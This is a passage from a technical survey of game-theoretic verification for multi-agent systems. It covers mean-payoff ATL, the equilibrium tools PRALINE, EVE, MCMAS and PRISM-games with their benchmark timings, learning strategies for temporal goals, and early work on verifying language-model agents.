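*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) extends ATL so that a formula can require a coalition to meet a temporal goal and keep an average payoff above a threshold with the same strategy, whatever the other agents do. In the paper's example, two warehouse robots can carry a pallet only if both choose the same loading bay, left or right, and other traffic may block the aisle. Each delivery earns 4 points for the production line that the bay serves, and each delay takes 1 point from both lines. If the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, always serving the left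 bay gives the left line an average of 1 and the right line −1/3. Alternating between the bays gives each line 1/3, and no strategy can guarantee both lines more than that.

Checking such formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete if each threshold concerns a single quantity, which is the same complexity as for temporal goals without averages. The problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete for several quantities if strategies must have finite memory. Without that restriction, its complexity for several quantities is open.

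Achieving the best average reward can also require infinite memory. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it spends at its dock and nothing at an inspection point one step away, which it must visit infinitely often. To average exactly 1, it must make its visits ever rarer, which requires counting without limit. A finite controller that leaves the dock on every n-th step achieves (n − 1)/n. Najib proves that finite memory suffices for any threshold below the best possible average, but that the memory may have to grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator.

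The constrained equilibrium problem is less tractable under other ways of counting costs and rewards. Brice proves that it is undecidable in energy games, where an agent must never let its battery run empty. In discounted games, where later rewards count for less, it is at least as hard as a number problem whose decidability has long been open.

### What a designer gives up

A one-way chain of information works only if no robot needs to know anything that only a robot further down the chain can see. Sharing everything at each meeting avoids this restriction, but competing owners may not want their robots to reveal so much. A limit on program size is less intrusive, but a failed search shows only that no solution exists within that limit.

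Approximate equilibria assume that agents ignore small gains, which is a poor assumption when the prize is large. A fixed last step weakens threats, because nobody can punish an agent afterwards. In the file-sharing network, if each upload has a small cost, neither agent has a reason to upload in the last step. Refusing then is no punishment for refusing one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step, so neither agent ever uploads. Tit for tat works only if neither agent knows when the game will end. Treating agents as extremely cautious makes a one-in-a-million risk of a crash as bad as a certain crash.

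To use costs, the designer must know each agent's goal and the cost of each of its steps. In the two-state game, changing a cost from 0 to 1 removes every equilibrium. Averages are less sensitive to individual steps, but they ignore anything that happens only for a limited time, so the warehouse robots could stand idle for a year and still achieve an average of 1/3.

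## Software tools, robot applications and the sizes they reach

Several research groups have implemented these algorithms. Their programs use different assumptions about memory, observation and chance, so two programs can give different answers for the same graph.

| Tool | Agents' goals | Question it answers | Strategies it considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRALINE | payoffs that recur forever, including Büchi goals | which pure Nash equilibria exist? | pure, based on past states |
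| EVE | LTL formulas | does an equilibrium exist, and does a property hold in some or all equilibria? | pure, based on past states and actions |
| MCMAS, Strategy Logic version | part of a Strategy Logic formula | does the formula hold? | memoryless |
| PRISM-games 3 | probabilities and rewards | what can a coalition guarantee, and which equilibrium has the highest total? | randomised |

### PRALINE

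Romain Brenguier wrote *PRALINE* at LSV, a French computer science laboratory. The tool finds equilibria through the suspect game. Its input is a short text file that lists the state variables, each agent's actions and their effects, and a payoff formula for each agent. Each agent tries to maximise the highest payoff it receives infinitely often. If all payoffs are 0 or 1, this is a Büchi goal.

In one of the examples supplied with PRALINE, two devices share a wireless channel, and each has enough energy to transmit once. If only one transmits, its message gets through, and if both transmit at the same moment, both messages are lost. The game's five states and ten transitions match those of the bridge game exactly, with "transmit" in place of "go". PRALINE finds one equilibrium payoff, in which both messages get through, just as both robots cross in every pure equilibrium of the bridge game.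 The user can then play Adam against the computed strategy. At each step the program displays the suspects and Eve's proposed joint move, and the user either accepts the resulting state or types in a different one.

In a second example, which involves a threat, two phones can each raise their transmission power to level 1 or 2. More power improves a phone's signal, but it uses energy and disturbs the other phone. The game has nine states and 25 transitions. PRALINE finds two equilibrium payoffs, 94 for each phone if both end at level 2 and 110 for each if both stop at level 1. If phone 1 deviates from the better equilibrium by going to level 2, its payoff rises to 131. The program then identifies phone 1 as the only suspect, and Eve moves phone 2 to level 2 as well, which reduces phone 1's payoff to 94. By the game's payoff formula, this response also raises phone 2's payoff from 77 to 94,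 so the threat is credible.

### EVE and MCMAS

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment of Gutierrez and colleagues, accepts any LTL formula as a goal. The user describes each agent by guarded commands and can add a formula to check against the equilibria. EVE builds the product game and then follows the same three steps as the method for GR(1) goals, except that it solves a parity game to find the states from which the other agents can make a given agent fail. It solves one parity game per agent, but may have to repeat the remaining steps for every possible set of winners, or 256 times for eight agents. Gutierrez and colleagues chose this design over the suspect game because it uses less memory, although it requires more repetitions.

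MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems, a program that tests whether a model satisfies a formula. One version accepts formulas in Strategy Logic, which can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium. MCMAS avoids much of the computation needed to check such formulas by considering only memoryless strategies, so it can miss equilibria that need memory.

Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS on a game much like the earlier one in which C wants nobody to leave s. In one version, C's counterpart can punish the right agent only if it sees actions. EVE found an equilibrium in this version, but PRALINE and MCMAS did not, because their strategies depend only on states. In another version, where seeing states is enough, all three tools found an equilibrium in games with six and nine states. With twelve states, MCMAS wrongly reported that there was none, while EVE and PRALINE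 each found one within nine seconds.

Two related tools answer different questions. EAGLE checks whether given strategies form an equilibrium, and UPPAAL approximates equilibria in quantitative games by statistical methods.

### Running times for equilibria

In 2020, Gutierrez and colleagues published a comparison of the tools' running times, measured on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and a limit of two hours per run. The agents in their first test are the gossiping servers described earlier. The table gives the time each tool needed to decide whether an equilibrium exists.

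| Servers | States | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 761 s |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.3 s | 10 s | over 2 h |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 s | 255 s | over 2 h |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 s | 5,156 s | over 2 h |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 s | over 2 h | over 2 h |

Each additional server doubles the number of states and triples the number of transitions. EVE's running time grows faster, by a factor of 5 from four to five servers and 23 from seven to eight, so a ninth server would take it past the time limit.

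Checking a property of the equilibria takes longer still. PRALINE and MCMAS have no direct way to do it, so Gutierrez and colleagues added two agents who play matching pennies. Both win if the property holds; otherwise one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The enlarged game has an equilibrium exactly if the original has one in which the property holds, but the new agents multiply the number of joint moves by four. Within two hours, EVE could check properties for up to six servers, and the other two tools for up to four. EVE confirmed, for example, that in every equilibrium at least one server returns to its clients infinitely often.

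The second test is a voting protocol for access to shared data, where the number of states grows by only one with each agent. With eight agents, the protocol has nine states and 1,280 transitions. EVE took 167 seconds to decide whether an equilibrium exists and 747 seconds to check a property of all equilibria. PRALINE timed out at eight agents, and MCMAS timed out at six.

EVE spends most of its running time translating the goals and the model into a parity game, which it then solves comparatively quickly. Faster algorithms for parity games would therefore do little to help it handle larger systems.

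### PRISM-games and chance

PRISM-games 3, released in 2020, solves concurrent games with random transitions and randomised strategies. It can compute what a coalition can guarantee against all the other players, or find an equilibrium between coalitions with different objectives.

For the first question, the program repeatedly solves a one-shot game in every state. The bridge with a hostile B illustrates the calculation. Let vₜ be the highest probability of crossing that A can guarantee from *both waiting* with t steps left. For t of at least 2, A's prospects after the next joint move are:

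| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 1 |
| A waits | 1 | vₜ₋₁ |

The value of this one-shot game is vₜ = 1/(2 − vₜ₋₁). Since v₁ = 0, this gives vₜ = (t − 1)/t, the same values already found by backward induction. They slowly approach 1, the true value of the game without a time limit. A program that stops as soon as the value changes by less than one in a million would stop after about 1,000 rounds and return 0.999. The developers of PRISM-games acknowledge that stopping rules of this kind can produce inaccurate results.

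To find an equilibrium, the program works with two or more payoffs in each state. With two coalitions, it finds all equilibria of the one-shot game and picks one with the highest total payoff. In *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, Santos (2020) describes the computation as exact if the agents' objectives cover a fixed number of steps and approximate otherwise. The algorithms are designed for a variant of stopping games (games that end with probability 1).

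The 2020 release of PRISM-games could analyse concurrent games with more than three million states using 8 GB of memory. The largest games in EVE's published tests had fewer than 1,300 states, but the two tools solve different problems. EVE builds an automaton for every agent's LTL formula and may try every set of winners. PRISM-games uses simpler objectives and groups the agents into coalitions, so the number of agents matters less than the number of actions in each state.

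*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (January 2026) provides newer timings. It extends PRISM-games to two-agent games whose probabilities are known only to lie within a range, and computes what an agent can guarantee under the least favourable probabilities in that range. When the agents' objectives were opposed, solving a game took at most twice as long as solving the same game with exact probabilities. The tool solved all the test games with opposed objectives within two hours, except the larger versions of a model of a user-run network.

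### Two robots on a grid

Gutierrez and colleagues used EVE on a problem similar to the bridge. Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each has the goal of reaching the other's starting corner. At each step they can move one cell horizontally or vertically. Randomly placed obstacles occupy some cells. The model stores the robots' positions as binary numbers, and each goal is an LTL formula of the form F (the robot is in its target corner). EVE also checks whether there is an equilibrium in which the robots never occupy the same cell at the same time.

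On an empty 3 × 3 grid, such an equilibrium is easy to find by hand. Robot 1 goes round the edge through the top right corner, and robot 2 through the bottom left corner. Both arrive after four steps without meeting. Each controller lists cells and the next move from each, and it needs no threats because both robots win.

The robots can also collide in equilibrium. If both pass through the centre cell at the second step, they still reach their corners, because the model lets them share a cell and neither goal rules out collisions. "The robots never collide" therefore holds in some equilibria but not all. To rely on it, the designer has to install both controllers from a collision-free solution, or penalise collisions in the model, as the *crash* state does on the bridge.

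The table gives average results over five random layouts for each size.

| Grid | Cells with obstacles | States | Does an equilibrium exist? | Is there one without collisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 6 | 40 | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| 5 × 5 | 10 | 94 | 4.7 s | 22.5 s |
| 7 × 7 | 21 | 228 | 17.7 s | 48.9 s |

The last column jumps from 4 × 4 to 5 × 5 because positions are encoded in binary. A fifth row or column needs a third binary digit, and the automaton for collisions compares the two positions digit by digit. The largest grids had 10 × 10 cells and 916 states on average. Gutierrez and colleagues report only solver times for these grids, with no runs on physical robots or in a simulator. They chose their case studies to measure the tool's speed, not to solve a practical problem.

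Santos's case studies for PRISM-games include a similar problem, in which two robots have to reach their goals without crashing. The grid has 10 × 10 cells, obstacles hold up robots at random, and both robots fail if they collide. Equilibrium controllers give the robots a higher average probability of succeeding within a limited number of steps than one robot can secure alone. These results are also calculations on a model.

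Yes-or-no goals, such as reaching a place, don't capture everything that matters in real robot tasks. Almagor and colleagues mention that in a surveillance task, a designer also cares about how much battery power each robot uses on uneven ground and how much area it covers.

### Learning strategies when the probabilities are unknown

All four tools need a complete model. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies games where the agents do not know the transition probabilities and have to learn by playing. Each agent has an LTLf goal and a required probability, such as "avoid the guard and all collisions in at least half of all episodes". The method translates each goal into a deterministic automaton and gives the agent a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the automaton accepts. The agent's average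 reward is the probability that it meets its goal.

They tested the method on eight games:

- In two games, a guard tries to keep one or two intruders from reaching a place, and the intruders try to reach it without colliding. Moves sometimes slip.
- In two others, the guard tries to touch one or two intruders, who try to avoid the guard and all collisions.
- In Coins, each of two agents wants to collect a coin of its own colour before one of the other colour.
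- In Stag Hunt, two agents choose between two kinds of prey for 20 rounds and want to settle into cooperation.
- In Commons Harvest, each of four agents wants to collect an apple without ever being hit by another agent's beam.
- In Territory, each of two agents wants to be the first to claim a resource.

The comparison covers five learning methods. In IPPO and IQL, each agent trains its own neural network and treats the other agents as part of its environment. PR2-IPPO and PR2-IQL add a model of how the others may respond to each of the agent's actions. Nash-Q keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every joint move and plays an equilibrium of the resulting one-shot game. Each method also has a variant with replay, which reuses a recorded episode as if the agent had been at a different stage of its goal. Adalat and colleagues also trained each method on hand-written rewards for comparison.

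The next table shows, for each game, the method with the highest success rate for any single agent. The third column gives the share of test episodes in which each agent met its goal, with the required share in brackets.

| Game | Method | Success rate (required) | Estimated gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, one intruder | PR2-IPPO | guard 0.979 (0.1), intruder 0.020 (0.75) | 0.000 |
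| Touch, one intruder | PR2-IPPO | guard 0.000 (0.3), intruder 1.000 (0.5) | 0.000 |
| Reach, two intruders | PR2-IQL with replay | guard 0.011 (0.5), each intruder 0.975 (0.1) | 0.008 |
| Touch, two intruders | IQL with replay | guard 0.030 (0.05), each intruder 0.969 (0.8) | 0.002 |
| Coins | IPPO with replay | 0.507 and 0.503 (0.4 each) | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | Nash-Q with replay | 1.000 and 1.000 (0.9 each) | 0.000 |
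| Commons Harvest | IQL with replay | 0.817 (0.8), 0.608 (0.7), 0.001 (0.3), 0.005 (0.2) | 0.206 |
| Territory | IQL | 0.923 (0.25), 0.054 (0.2) | 0.031 |

#### What is certified

The success rates come with a statistical guarantee. After training, Adalat and colleagues fixed the strategies and ran 1,000 new episodes for each of five training runs. If an agent meets its goal in a share p of n independent episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true success probability differs from p by at most

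√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. To cover all agents at once, δ is divided by their number, which widens the margin slightly. A requirement counts as certified if the lower end of the interval reaches the required share.

In seven of the eight games, the most successful agent's requirement was certified in all five runs. Every agent's requirement was certified in all five runs only in Coins and Stag Hunt. Some failures are unavoidable however long the agents train. Adalat and colleagues calculated that, in the touch game with one intruder, no approximate equilibrium lets the guard succeed with probability above about 0.18, which is below its requirement of 0.3.

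#### What is only estimated

It is much harder to establish whether an agent could gain by deviating. Even with known probabilities, checking a Nash equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of steps is EXPTIME-complete, according to *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*. Adalat and colleagues instead freeze all agents but one, train that agent further for a limited time, and measure its improvement. The last column of the table adds up these improvements over all agents.

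A small total does not prove that the strategies are close to an equilibrium, because the extra training may miss a better strategy and the measurement uses few episodes. With 32 episodes and two agents, the statistical margin is about 0.52, about ten times the 0.05 tolerance that Adalat and colleagues set for an approximate equilibrium.

In the touch game with one intruder, the trained strategies are not an approximate equilibrium at the chosen tolerance, despite the perfect score. The guard's reported minimax value is about 0.13, which means that some strategy gives it at least that probability of success against any intruder. The trained guard's success rate was 0.000, so it could gain about 0.13 by changing its strategy, but the search found no improvement.

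Nash-Q is the only one of the five methods for which Adalat and colleagues prove convergence to an equilibrium. One of the proof's assumptions is that small errors in the estimated payoffs cause only small changes in the payoffs of the equilibrium the method selects. Nash-Q's tables grow quickly, and it finished only on Stag Hunt, exceeding a 96-hour limit on the other seven games.

### Language-model agents

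No published study appears to have used a concurrent-game solver on agents driven by language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026) reports no known work linking verification in strategic logics such as ATL to these agents' negotiation protocols. Its software checks individual messages against fixed rules during a negotiation. This is fast enough for live use, but it does not prove that a property holds in every state the negotiation could reach.

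The closest work, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), concerns a single agent. It presents a tool that turns a language model's behaviour in a task into a finite graph. The tool puts the current state in a prompt, gets an action from the language model, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state. A model checker then calculates, for example, how likely a vehicle is to run out of fuel. The graph contains only the states that the language model's actions can lead to, so it can be much smaller than a graph of the full task.

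The same method could supply one agent's controller in a game, although the other agents would add choices that this graph does not contain. On the bridge, A has a choice in only two states, so two prompts would be enough to obtain a language model's controller for A. The methods for checking a given controller against rational replies would then apply. This works only if the model's answer depends on the current state alone. If it also depends on the conversation so far, every new message creates a new state.

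Long tasks are difficult to check even without opponents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes studies that translate a language model's plans into graphs and check them against temporal formulas. One line of work checks task assignments for several robots, which must avoid collisions and complete tasks in the right order. None of the studies in the survey applies model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that can take hundreds of actions.
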